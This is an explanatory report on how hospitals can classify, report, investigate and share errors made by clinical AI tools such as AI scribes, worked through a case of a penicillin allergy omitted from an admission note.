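Reviewers need common categories to see whether an AI scribe mostly omits things or mostly invents them. *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI* (Hose, Handley and colleagues, 2025) groups the errors of AI that generates text by stage, input or output, and lists specific types for each. The definitions and examples of the output types below come from *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025), a study by the same MedStar group.

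| Type | Definition | Example from a scribe's note |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out key information | Does not say which ear the doctor examined |
| Addition | Adds inappropriate or irrelevant information | Says the patient takes a medicine for flare-ups she never mentioned |
| Wrong output | Gives an incorrect response | Links the contrast dye to the wrong test |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | Technically correct but wrong for the clinical context | Dwells on steroid injections that do not matter to the visit |

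Hose and colleagues tried the system on a chatbot for patients and on an AI scribe. The chatbot made 45 errors answering 27 medical questions. Omissions were the most common type, at 42%, and reviewers rated a quarter of the errors as having high clinical significance. The scribe made 66 errors over 11 simulated visits, and 83% were omissions. Reviewers rated 45% of the scribe's errors as having moderate clinical significance and the rest as having low significance.

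Biro tested two scribes with 11 scripts. One scribe also made 66 errors, 83% of them omissions, so the two papers probably describe the same data and should not count as separate confirmations. Of the other scribe's errors, 54% were omissions and 25% were irrelevant or misplaced text. Both of Hose's tests concerned errors in the output, so they give little idea of how well the input half works.

The person filing the report should not have to choose the error type. In Biro's study, two reviewers sorted each error independently and then discussed their disagreements, which a nurse can't do at the end of a shift. In *Nurse and Other Healthcare Managers' Experiences and Recommendations for Patient Incident Reporting*, managers in focus groups complained that people often classify ordinary incidents inconsistently too.

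Some errors are hard to classify, even for experts. Fox and colleagues tried to sort 618 errors into the same four types and could not place 41. In one consultation, a doctor proposed a thumb splint but immediately chose a wrist brace instead. Two of the scribes recorded the thumb splint as fitted. One reviewer might reasonably call that a wrong output, while another might call it an addition.

Jabin, in *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems* (2026), argues that adding categories cannot solve this kind of problem. He thinks that classifying incidents involving health software breaks up interactions between people and technology, hides how a fault developed over time, shows little about how far it spread, and makes it too easy to settle on "use error". He offers no new data, but the weaknesses he describes would matter for AI. A report filed only as "omission,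 corrected by doctor" does not show that the omissions began with Tuesday's update or that forty clinics use the same AI scribe. A hospital can keep the categories for counting, as Jabin would, and still ask reporters to describe what happened in their own words. It should also leave "user failed to check" off the list of error types, because the report is about the tool rather than the user.

### A missing penicillin allergy

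Allergy and medication errors were the largest group in Fox's audit, with 111 of the 618 findings. In one case, the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note included a prescription and no allergy status. In another, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to the allergy question, and the scribe recorded a definite allergy to aspirin, which could have led doctors to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

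Suppose a patient on a surgical admissions unit tells the doctor that penicillin once made her face swell. The AI scribe leaves this out, and the doctor signs the note. Two hours later a second doctor, working from the note, orders co-amoxiclav, an antibiotic that contains a penicillin. The nurse asks about allergies before giving the first dose, and the patient tells her. The nurse holds the dose and phones the doctor, who changes the drug and corrects the allergy record. The nurse files a report only after this, opening it from the admission note so that the software can attach the details.

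| Field | Entry | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | AI scribe, no version available | Software |
| Setting | Surgical admissions unit, admission note | Software |
| Input | Recording of the admission interview, saved for review | Software |
| Output | Draft of 14:06, nothing under allergies | Software |
| User response | Signed at 14:11 with two edits, neither about allergies | Software |
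| What was wrong | "Patient told admitting doctor penicillin made her face swell. Missing from note." | Nurse |
| What happened next | "Co-amoxiclav ordered. Asked about allergies before first dose and held it." | Nurse |
| Severity | Caught at 16:20, before it reached the patient. Could have caused serious harm. | Nurse, from a menu |
| Is anyone still at risk? | "Allergy now on record. Not sure about other patients." | Nurse |
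| Exposure | 212 notes drafted on the unit in the past week | Software |
| Time of report | 16:31 | Software |

Typing the nurse's 32 words takes just over a minute at 30 words a minute, and opening the form and using the menu might take another. Two minutes is only an estimate, so a hospital should time this with its own staff. Looking up and typing the other entries would take her far longer.

She does not have to decide whether the scribe was at fault. Perhaps the patient never mentioned the allergy during the admission interview, or the doctor deleted it from the draft. Reviewers can check the recording and the two versions of the note, then classify the error as an omission. Had the doctor noticed the gap before signing, the doctor could have restored the allergy, pressed a flag in the scribe app and chosen "left out" in about ten seconds. That report would be less detailed, but ten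 like it could reveal the fault before anyone ordered the wrong antibiotic.

### Who learns the reporter's name

Confidential reporting, as in the aviation scheme, lets reviewers question the reporter and tell her what they found, but only if she trusts the small team that knows her name. Staff could lose that trust for years after a single leak. Anonymous reporting better protects someone who fears her manager, but reviewers can't follow up with her.

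Full anonymity is harder to provide when software fills in the form. In the allergy case, the log would show who had the admission note open at 16:31, and the medication chart would show who held the dose. To make the report anonymous, the hospital would have to remove the times and perhaps the patient's identity, and then it could no longer find the recording. Confidential reporting is probably the better default for AI errors, with an anonymous option for people who would otherwise stay silent. The hospital should tell staff exactly who can see their names and when it would have to disclose them, for example if a crime was involved.

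The doctor who signed the note also needs protection. The report includes her two edits so reviewers can tell whether the AI scribe or a person removed the allergy from the note, but her manager can get the scribe fixed without knowing her name.

Hospitals also have to decide whether reports should go through the line manager. In the system Putri and colleagues developed, head nurses can revise or reject a report before the quality and safety staff do the final review. A head nurse knows the ward, can correct a misunderstanding and may see that other patients need help. But the head nurse might also have told staff to skip a check, and a nurse who knows that may not file a report at all.

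A hospital can avoid that conflict by sending reports straight to the patient-safety team, much as NHS exception reporting now bypasses a doctor's supervisor. But the ward may then learn of a danger late, and the safety team may misread a report because it lacks local knowledge. One compromise is to immediately tell the shift lead about the fault and any patients at risk, without naming the reporter, and to let the manager comment on the report but not change or reject it. On a small ward, the manager may still guess who filed it.

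### When each override needs a justification

Some software requires users to give a reason whenever they reject its advice. These reasons can be useful. If twenty nurses all write "old blood result", for example, they have found a fault. But the nurses are being asked to explain their own decisions, so they may answer defensively. In an AI exception report, they would instead describe what was wrong with the output.

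Requiring staff to justify overrides also adds work only when they disagree with the software. Suppose a triage nurse sees 40 patients in a shift and disagrees with the software about six of them. If each override takes 30 seconds to justify, she spends three extra minutes on her disagreements. On a busy night she might let two doubtful rankings stand. The hospital would then record that she agreed with the software 90% of the time, when the true figure was 85%. A manager could take the higher figure to mean the software was working well, and her remaining overrides would look more unusual and perhaps attract more questions.

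TechTarget reports that 58% of nurses in the Black Book survey spent more time explaining their decisions to managers or to quality, IT and compliance staff.

Some overrides do need an explanation. If a doctor orders a drug despite a warning of a deadly interaction, the reason should go in the patient's notes so the next doctor can see it, as it would if a pharmacist had given the warning. To collect feedback on the tool, the hospital could offer an optional menu with choices such as "data out of date" or "does not fit what I see". It could also ask users about a small random sample of the outputs they accepted. Nurses would then sometimes have to answer a question when they agreed with the software too, and the hospital might discover outputs they had accepted despite their doubts. The hospital should not judge anyone's performance by their override rate, since a high rate may mean only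 that the nurse works where the tool does badly.

### What to measure

A hospital should track **reports per 1,000 uses** for each tool, because the number of reports means little without the number of uses. It should also count how many different people report. In Dai's study, one user wrote almost a third of the comments, so the total would have dropped sharply if that user had gone on leave, even if the AI scribe had stayed the same.

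The **share of near misses** shows whether staff report problems before anyone is harmed. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports to the US device regulator on machine-learning devices, in which only 4% described near misses and 16% described actual harm. A hospital with similar figures would probably be learning about most faults too late. The share can also rise for a bad reason, such as staff becoming afraid to report harm, so the hospital should also check the number of near-miss and harm reports.

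The **time from event to report** is more useful when the hospital splits it into the time taken to discover the error and the time taken to report it after that. In the allergy case, the nurse discovered the error two hours and 14 minutes after the scribe produced the draft, and she reported it 11 minutes later. The first interval depends on how easy the error is to notice, while the second depends more on how easy and safe it is to report. If an omission comes to light after six months and the nurse reports it that afternoon, the reporting form did not cause the delay.

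When the hospital checks a sample of outputs to estimate the true error rate, it has to use the same standard every time. Fox and colleagues had an AI reviewer judge the same suspected errors under strict and lenient instructions, and it confirmed 9.3% of them under the strict instructions and 79.0% under the lenient ones. A hospital that changed its instructions between two audits could mistake the effect of the new instructions for a change in the AI scribe's accuracy.

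If managers set a target for fewer reports, staff may meet it by leaving errors unreported. Suppose staff on a ward report nine of an AI scribe's omissions in a month, and their manager sets a target of no more than four. Only the supplier can make the scribe more accurate, but staff can easily meet the target by not reporting five of the omissions. They would probably drop the near misses first, since nobody came to harm, and the hospital would lose its earliest warnings while its figures seemed to improve.

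## What happens after a report

The nurse's own patient is safe by the time she reports the missing penicillin allergy at 16:31. But the AI scribe is still drafting notes on other wards, and some of those may be missing allergies too. Her report protects those patients only if someone reads it soon and checks the scribe's other notes.

### One nurse and a hospital full of dead pagers

The Pennsylvania nurse who discovered that her unit's pagers had stopped receiving alarms got a much faster response than most reporters do. According to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, her pager was working when her shift began at 7 p.m. At around 10 p.m., she told her unit director that it was missing alarms for a patient with an abnormal heart rhythm. After testing the other pagers and assigning a nurse to watch the heart monitor, she checked with the nursing supervisor and notified clinical engineering.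 The failure affected the whole hospital, but no other unit had noticed it. The engineers rebooted the system, and the pagers were receiving alarms again by 12:30 a.m.

The failure was silent and affected every ward at once, as a failed sepsis or deterioration score would, so the case is relevant even though it did not involve AI. The nurse also acted in a sensible order. She confirmed the fault, found out how far it extended and protected the patients before anyone knew the cause.

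The pagers could have failed at any time after 7 p.m., so patients may have gone up to three hours without an alarm reaching a nurse. The Authority does not mention anyone going back to check the alarms from those hours, though after an AI error, reviewing the period when the system was failing can be most of the work.

### Reports that nobody opens

The nurse got a fast response partly because she spoke to people who could act. A written report can wait much longer. *Nurse and Other Healthcare Managers' Experiences and Recommendations for Patient Incident Reporting* draws on interviews with 16 people who handle incident reports in Finnish health and social services, mostly nurse managers. Some units always dealt with reports on time, while in others a report could sit untouched for two years. Reports piled up towards the end of the year, and one new manager inherited dozens on events she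 knew nothing about. Managers short of time sometimes marked reports as finished without doing anything. One manager regularly forwarded reports to senior management and had "never received a single answer from there".

The managers' software emailed them when a report arrived but did not flag the urgent ones. They wanted a loud alert on their phones for any event that had killed a patient or could have. Some thought staff should phone them instead, which a hospital can arrange without buying anything.

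*Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* (Koskiniemi, Syyrilä and colleagues, 2025) analysed written comments from 117 users in two Finnish counties. The people who handle reports are often unit managers with many other duties. The software was slow and sometimes crashed halfway through a report. One handler printed the reports, worked on paper and typed in the results afterwards, while others compiled statistics by hand. Some reports went to the wrong unit, or waited because the only person who could open them was on holiday.

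These comments came from a minority of the 755 survey respondents, and some questions invited complaints, so they don't show how common the problems are. Many respondents worked in social care, but an AI report that goes into the same queue can get stuck in the same ways. If ten wards each report one missing allergy and ten managers each close one report, nobody will see that the same fault caused all ten.

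### The first hour

A person should reply to the nurse, tell her who has taken on the report, and ask whether she has seen the problem before. An automatic thank-you can go out before anyone has read the report, and Koskiniemi's respondents were unhappy with the ones they received. Even a willing reporter may not know whom to call. The nonprofit Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) advises hospitals never to leave a contact blank in their incident plans, because the gap "will appear at the worst possible moment".

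The doctor who signed the note may also need a call. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of the NHS and found that staff needed personal support soon after an incident. Some operating-room staff were reluctant to ask for it because they thought asking looked weak.

Whoever takes the report then has to make sure the patient is still safe. Correcting the admission note does not correct its copies. The allergy may also be missing from a referral or discharge letter that another doctor may rely on next month.

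The hospital also has to save the recording, the draft, the signed note, the exact time and, if possible, the software version. This step fails most often when the supplier holds the only copy of the log and deletes it on a schedule, or when the hospital keeps the signed note but not the draft. Restarting a system can also wipe records. The engineers in Pennsylvania were right to restart theirs anyway, because patients could not wait. With a scribe, saving records conflicts less with patient care, since doctors can type their own notes while IT saves the files. IT should also save a few dozen other drafts from the same day, so that reviewers have a comparison if the supplier changes the software.

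### Trying to make it happen again

Reviewers next run the saved recording through the scribe to see whether it drops the allergy again. One clean draft proves little, because such software can write a different note each time. If the fault appears in 30% of runs, there is a 34% chance (0.7³) that it won't appear in three runs, but only a 3% chance that it won't appear in ten.

An unannounced update from the supplier can ruin this test. If the supplier changed the scribe after it wrote the note, the reviewers are testing different software, and a clean result might mean that the update fixed the fault or that the error happened not to recur. A hospital could detect such updates by running the same set of old recordings through the scribe every night. A sudden shift in the results would suggest an update on that date. If reviewers still can't reproduce the error, they should not dismiss the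 report, because the recording and the draft show that it happened once.

Reviewers can check a risk score by changing one input at a time. AMA's *Right processes, people are critical to health AI implementation* describes a six-month-old with a respiratory virus who was doing fine and needed a short hospital stay only for oxygen. A newly installed AI tool put the infant's risk of death at 85%. The paediatrician, Margaret Lozovatsky, noticed because the number made no sense to her. Such a score could come from one wrong value in the chart or from a tool that misjudges infants in general. Running the tool on other healthy-looking infants would help reviewers tell which. If those infants all scored high, the hospital would have many more charts to check.

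### Finding the other patients

A look-back is a search for other patients affected by the same error. Suppose the scribe has drafted 12,000 notes since the last known update. If checking one note against its recording takes five minutes, checking them all takes 1,000 hours, so the hospital has to narrow the search.

The review could start with notes that list nothing under allergies even though the transcript contains "allergy", "allergic" or "penicillin". Checking 240 such notes would take 20 hours, so reviewers should begin with those of patients who are in hospital now and have a new drug order.

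The search will miss a patient who said that "those pink tablets" made her throat close. To estimate how many such cases remain, reviewers could check a random 300 of the other 11,760 notes. Even if they find none, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, or nearly 120 notes, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the sample size. The hospital then has to decide whether to keep looking, and it should record that decision rather than announce that no other patients were affected.

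Without a version history, reviewers don't know how far back to search. They can work backwards a week at a time until they find no more errors, though a rare error may be absent one week and still appear in earlier ones. If the recordings are gone, they have to ask patients about their allergies again.

Sometimes the hospital cannot identify the affected patients. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* describes a chatbot whose logs held nothing that directly identified its users. When it failed to escalate a conversation that needed it, the researchers could not follow up with the person. They reconsidered anonymity but kept it because it makes people more willing to disclose stigmatised problems. That benefit may justify losing the ability to follow up in a public information service, but a hospital should not accept that loss for a tool that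 influences treatment.

### Warn staff, restrict the tool or switch it off

The tool may repeat the error during the look-back. In an emergency, the hospital has to decide what to do about the tool before it knows how many patients the error has reached.

A warning is enough only if staff can catch the error once they know about it. Doctors can ask about allergies again and type in the answer, so a warning about the scribe might work for a few days. A warning would not work for a deterioration score that has stopped sending alerts, because staff would have nothing to check.

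Restricting a tool makes sense when the fault is confined to one use or one group of patients. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* gives the example of software that rules out prostate cancer on scans and starts to miss more cancers under one scanner setting. The hospital could disable the rule-out function only for that setting and send those scans to radiologists until the supplier fixes the fault.

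A hospital should switch a tool off if all of these are true:

- the error could seriously harm someone
- staff cannot reliably catch it
- the hospital cannot confine it to part of the tool
- working without the tool is safer than working with the fault.

The last condition matters because, as *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* warns, hospitals may disable a system without trying to correct it, disrupting the care that relied on it. Joyce and colleagues advise preparing a substitute workflow before the tool goes into use. For example, if software has been moving suspected strokes to the front of the scan queue, someone has to do the sorting when it stops.

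Deciding in advance when to pause a tool also helps, since a manager may hesitate to switch off an expensive system at night. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* suggests pausing a tool after a serious error attributable to it, or when the error rate passes a set threshold. Its authors acknowledge that nobody has evaluated whether their proposals reduce harm.

KHI's guide lets the chief medical officer suspend a tool immediately over patient safety. The IT director can also suspend one immediately over cybersecurity or technical problems, and then has 24 hours to tell the chief medical officer. That is too long for an alerting tool, because nurses who don't know it is off will assume that a patient is fine when no alert appears.

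### How fast to respond

Duke Health escalates high-severity AI events to its AI governance leaders "in a timely fashion" but doesn't specify a number of hours. The levels below are an untested proposal, not a published hospital policy. All times are measured from when the report is made.

| Level | When it applies | A person replies | Decision about the tool | Look-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The error has seriously harmed a patient, or others may be in danger now | 15 minutes, by phone | 1 hour | Current inpatients in 4 hours, others in 24 |
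| Serious | The error could cause serious harm, but staff caught it and can guard against it | 1 hour | 8 hours | Current inpatients in 24 hours, others in a week |
| Moderate | A wrong fact could affect care but is unlikely to do serious harm | Next working day | 1 week | A sample in 2 weeks |
| Low | The output is a nuisance but contains no wrong facts | 1 week | Monthly review | Only if reports recur |

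The level depends on what the error could do to the next patient. Duke's dashboards sort events into harm, mitigated harm and near miss. These categories are useful for counting, but the penicillin case would be only a near miss. Duke's reviewers also record the potential for harm, which is the better guide to urgency. The penicillin report would be rated serious, so someone would call the nurse by 17:31. If a second ward then found a patient who had received the drug despite an allergy, the report would become critical.

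When staff are unsure, they should choose the higher level and let a reviewer lower it. But if reviewers lower most of the critical reports, the people on call will stop hurrying, so the hospital should tighten the definition of "critical".

Grading also saves effort. Louch and colleagues include a study of an NHS endoscopy department that matched the depth of each investigation to the incident. Of 73 incidents, six got a full hospital-level investigation and 12 got a shorter one. The department's lead examined 53, and the other two got a structured review of the care.

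### The cause and the supplier

In one NHS study that Louch and colleagues reviewed, staff took an average of 17.9 days to investigate and close a report about radiation from CT scans. An AI scribe that drafts 1,000 notes a day would write almost 18,000 more notes in that time. The hospital therefore has to act on the tool before finding the cause.

After a report, the hospital still has to find the cause of the error. *Algorithmovigilance* compares AI errors with suspected side effects of drugs, where a report shows only that the drug might be to blame. If doctors withdraw the wrong drug, patients lose a useful treatment and whatever caused the harm stays in use. An AI error can also come from poor data, a scanner, other software or the way people use the tool. For example, a muffled microphone in one clinic room could make a good AI scribe leave things out, and replacing the scribe wouldn't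 fix the problem.

Duke's AI reviewers work within the usual safety review, so people who can read the logs and people who know the patient's care discuss the cause together. The review can still fail if reviewers settle on the first plausible cause. They should check whether removing the suspected cause stops the error.

The hospital should contact the supplier as soon as it suspects the software, without waiting for the review to finish. It should send an example with the patient's identity removed, the time of the output and the results of the reruns. It should also ask whether the supplier has changed anything recently and whether other hospitals have the same problem.

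The ordinary reporting system may not reach outside providers. Koskiniemi's respondents could not forward reports to them and had to tell them some other way. A safety problem sent through a supplier's general help desk may wait behind password requests. Joyce and colleagues recommend a defined route for safety concerns.

A supplier can also cause problems by fixing the fault without announcing it. The hospital may then keep a restriction it no longer needs, or credit its own warning for the improvement. When the supplier announces a fix, the hospital should run the saved recordings through the new version before relying on it.

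### Telling the reporter what happened

Many staff who file a report never hear the outcome. Louch and colleagues cite a survey of 267 staff at five NHS hospitals, in which only 28% of those who had filed a report got feedback. Supervisors may act on a report without telling the person who filed it. In *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians*, a survey of 39 surgeons and surgical trainees, about two thirds thought feedback on changes was poor, although most believed that supervisors acted on reports.

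Staff say that feedback affects whether they report. A nurse interviewed for *Policy implementers' perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, a study of South African hospitals, said that without feedback, "I feel there is no point in me reporting something". Stock replies such as "we are recruiting" frustrated maternity staff in *Beyond the report*, but visible results and constructive feedback encouraged them to report.

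There is also some evidence from counts of reports. *Increasing Patient Safety Event Reporting Among Pediatric Residents* describes a 30-month programme that added one measure after another:

| Stage | Average reports per month |
|---|---|
| Before the programme | 0.6 |
| More education | 5.8 |
| Involving leaders | 8.8 |
| Feedback to residents | 12.3 |
| Financial incentive | 16.6 |

The paper credits feedback with the most significant increase, but its averages rose more with education (5.2) than with feedback (3.5), and the differences between the stages were not statistically significant. Each measure was also added to the earlier ones. The figures show that reporting can keep rising for more than two years in a programme that includes feedback, but not how much of the rise feedback caused.

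Better evidence may come from the SAFE Loop, a programme that Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues developed at a Los Angeles hospital and describe in *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (2025). The nurses on a unit help to choose one kind of medication error and report it for three months. Investigators interview them for 10 to 15 minutes each, work out a plan with the unit's leaders, and tell the nurses what they found and what will change. Pilot tests showed that the programme was feasible, and a trial has randomly assigned 20 units to it or to usual care. Feedback is only one of the programme's six parts, so even a clear success would not prove that feedback alone works.

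Hospitals need not wait for that trial before responding to reporters, since feedback takes few resources and reporters ask for it. The nurse in the penicillin case should hear what the recording showed, how many other affected patients the hospital found and what has changed. If the supplier needs two months to fix the scribe, the hospital should tell her that and explain what to do until then. It can post the same information on the ward for anyone who reported anonymously.

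### Finding the errors nobody reports

Even a hospital that handles reports well can respond only to errors that someone noticed. Repeated tests of the kind MedStar is planning can find others. In such a test, the hospital would give a tool made-up or saved cases with known answers and count its mistakes. In an audit, the hospital instead compares a random sample of the tool's real outputs with the recordings or other source records.

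| Method | What it finds best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reports | Rare or unexpected errors, and what they did to patients | Errors that staff do not notice or do not connect with the tool |
| Repeated tests | Changes after an update, and dangerous errors that the hospital already knows about | Faults outside the test cases, and problems in how staff use the tool |
| Sampled audits | Common errors in real use, including omissions | Rare errors, and errors that the source records cannot reveal |

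Suppose an AI scribe drafts 1,000 notes a day and makes a dangerous error in one of them each day, and each error has a 5% chance of leading to a report. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one report is 79%. An audit of 100 notes from that month has only about a 10% chance of including one of the errors. Now suppose the scribe leaves something out of 5% of its notes and staff never notice. The hospital will get no reports of these omissions, but the same audit has a 99% chance of finding at least one and will find about five on average.

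KHI recommends that the chief medical officer review patterns in clinicians' alert overrides, because an alert that most clinicians reject may have the wrong threshold. This review would not reveal patients for whom no alert appeared.

A small hospital cannot do all of this for every tool. Joyce and colleagues suggest that user feedback and occasional reviews may be enough for low-risk tools, while higher-risk ones need closer monitoring. Reports can also improve the tests. The hospital can remove the patient's identity from the penicillin recording and add it to the set it runs after each update, so that a new version that drops the allergy fails before doctors rely on it. The hospital should withhold some of these recordings from the supplier, which might otherwise adjust the scribe to pass the test without making it safer.

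## Reporting AI errors outside the hospital

A hospital can handle its own reports well and still miss a fault in a product that hundreds of hospitals use, because it sees too few of the errors. Suppose an AI scribe makes the same dangerous error in one of every 50,000 notes. A hospital that drafts 100,000 notes a year would have about two of these errors a year. If each has a 5% chance of leading to a report, the hospital would get one report every ten years on average. Two hundred such hospitals would together get about 20 reports a year, and someone who read them all could spot the pattern within months.

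That works only if the reports end up in the same place. If hospitals pass on one report in ten, whoever pools them gets two a year, and may not realise that both concern the same product unless both name it. The version matters too, because two hospitals with the same product may be running different software. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis of radiology AI devices in which 44.9% had received software updates.

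Pooling reports also helps a hospital that already has plenty of its own. If its AI scribe keeps leaving allergies out of notes and other hospitals on the same version don't have this problem, the hospital should check its own microphones and settings before blaming the supplier.

Sending reports outside the hospital can make staff more or less candid about AI errors. A nurse who expects the supplier to ignore her hospital may be more willing to report if a national body could take up the problem. A doctor who missed the error may be less willing if she thinks her account could reach a regulator or the patient's lawyer. The effect depends largely on which route the hospital uses and whether it has told staff what it sends to outside bodies.

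### What the law protects

A patient safety organization (PSO) is a US body to which hospitals can send safety reports with confidentiality protection under the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. AHRQ's *Meeting on the Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Safety Program* explains that PSOs collect, combine and analyse confidential information about the quality and safety of care, which the law calls patient safety work product.

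With some exceptions, nobody can subpoena this material or use it as evidence in a lawsuit. The Act also forbids a hospital from punishing an employee who reports in good faith, either directly to a PSO or to the hospital so that it can pass the report on. Both rules address employees' fear that a report about an AI error will be used against them.

The protection does not cover the patient's medical record or other records that the hospital keeps for its own purposes. In the penicillin case, the patient's lawyer could still obtain the signed note with the missing allergy, but usually not the analysis that the hospital wrote for its PSO. A hospital should explain this limit to staff in advance. If a manager promises that everything about an incident will stay secret and the note then appears in court, staff will probably trust later promises less.

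The PSO sends the hospital an analysis of its reports and of similar ones from elsewhere. PSOs can also contribute to a national database using AHRQ's Common Formats, a set of standard report fields that cover both near misses and events that reached a patient. HHS OIG reviewed the PSO programme and found that it had not made full use of newer technologies, including AI, that might improve the database. OIG also recommended clearer rules on cybersecurity and on how others may use the data. AHRQ agreed, but a hospital that does not know who can use its reports has a reason to withhold them.

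### ECRI's network and the Pennsylvania system

ECRI has run a Problem Reporting Network for medical devices since 1972 and extended it to AI on 25 August 2026. Health systems and individual clinicians can report a suspected AI error for free, whether or not it reached a patient. A nurse could use the network even if her hospital had no working reporting channel, though she would have to leave out anything that identified the patient.

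Clinicians and engineers at ECRI investigate each report and tell the person who sent it what they found. Staff who have never heard back from their own hospital may value that reply most. If the investigators identify a hazard, they warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. The network is confidential, but ECRI describes it as a complement to its PSO, so a hospital that wants the federal protection should check which of the two it is reporting to.

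It is too early to judge the AI part of the network. In November 2026 ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said that reports had begun to arrive, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). He also said that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in use. ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part, but Schabacker gave no timetable. Such measurements could show how often each device works properly, which error reports alone cannot.

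Reporting to ECRI is voluntary, but Pennsylvania law requires hospitals to report. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority asks that reports name the AI product so that it can look for patterns across the state and share the lessons with hospitals.

| Route | Who reports | Protection | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSO | Hospitals and other care providers, by choice | Federal law keeps the report confidential and mostly out of lawsuits | Analysis of the hospital's own and pooled reports |
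| ECRI's network | Health systems and clinicians, by choice | ECRI's promise of confidentiality | Findings for the sender, and public warnings about serious hazards |
| Pennsylvania | Hospitals in the state, by law | State law keeps the report confidential | Statewide patterns and lessons |
| FDA | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals, by law; staff and patients, by choice | The FDA removes names before it publishes the report | A public record, and sometimes a recall |

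### What FDA reports can show

Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and about malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. These rules apply only to medical devices, so they may not cover an AI scribe that only drafts notes.

An early analysis, published by Handley and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2024, shows how little can be learned about AI from the resulting reports. Of the 429 reports they read on AI-enabled devices, they judged that 108 (25%) might have involved the AI and that another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. A device that contains AI can still fail because of a broken cable, so a count of all reports on such devices overstates the number of AI errors. The true number in this sample could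 be well below 108, or as high as 256 if the AI was involved in every possible and unclear case.

Later work has found similar gaps in a larger set. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. None of the reports gave the location of the event. In 73%, nobody had recorded whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. These gaps are especially damaging for AI, because a tool that works well with one hospital's patients can work badly with another's.

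Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the 943 reports. Babic and colleagues caution that this does not show that the products are worse than others, since their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. The report categories are also unreliable. Only two reports were classified as deaths. Both involved people who used the glucose monitor, and neither family's account linked the death to the device.

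The form asks about death, injury or malfunction, and many AI problems do not fit those categories. A sepsis model that slowly becomes less accurate as a hospital's patients change has not malfunctioned the way a stopped pump has. No single patient's case would reveal the decline, so a nurse or manufacturer following the form may find nothing to report.

When an AI's output is wrong, the cause may be outside the AI. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* summarises a study of 266 FDA reports, 82% of which involved problems in acquiring the data that the AI needed. Only 11% involved problems with the device itself, including its algorithms. Problems with how people used the devices were more prominent among the events that harmed patients. A hospital that reports only "AI gave wrong result" therefore leaves out what data the tool received and what staff did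 with its answer, which is the information other hospitals most need.

### One device before and after AI

Even a large rise in reports can be hard to interpret, as with TruDi, a device that helps surgeons see where their instruments are inside a patient's sinuses. TruDi had been on the market for about three years when its maker announced in 2021 that it was adding machine learning. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the announcement, and it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. The later reports described injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these injuries allegedly happened after the system gave surgeons wrong information about the position of their instruments.

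Two patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their strokes. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

The reports rose from roughly three a year to about 25. If surgeons were using the device nine times as often, the rate per operation would hardly have changed. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt people to report events they would previously have left unreported. But a real ninefold increase in risk would look the same in the database. The number of operations before and after the change is missing, and the manufacturer is best placed to supply it.

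The rise was still a good reason to investigate. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched for 903 AI devices in the FDA's reports and in safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. Companies had recalled eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both, compared with 22 (2.7%) of the 826 that appeared in neither.

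So devices that attract reports are more likely to have serious problems. But those 22 make up about half of the study's 43 recalls, and a hospital watching both sources would have had no warning from either about the devices involved. Ren and colleagues may have missed some records because they matched them by manufacturer and device names. Even so, a hospital should not take an empty search result as evidence that its tool is safe.

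In 2026 the FDA began merging its databases on drugs, vaccines and other products into one system, AEMS, and planned to move device reports into it in May. A single search page may make reports easier to find, but they will still lack any details that nobody recorded.

### Blinded reports and a certificate

On 17 September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued guidance that covers how hospitals should share AI errors. According to National Law Review's *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Release First-of-Its-Kind Guidance* (2025), hospitals should report near misses, unsafe recommendations and performance failures without identifying details, so that the reports don't expose the hospital. They can report to a patient safety organization (PSO) or through the Joint Commission's existing process for sentinel events, which are events that cause death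 or serious harm. They can also contribute to CHAI's Health AI Registry, which pools blinded reports so that others can learn from them.

Blinding protects the hospital's reputation, but the registry can remove too much. Other users need the product's name to tell whether they have the same scribe, and the date to connect the error with an update. Reviewers also need a way to ask the hospital follow-up questions. The safest approach is to remove details that identify the patient, the staff and the hospital, and keep the product, the version and the circumstances.

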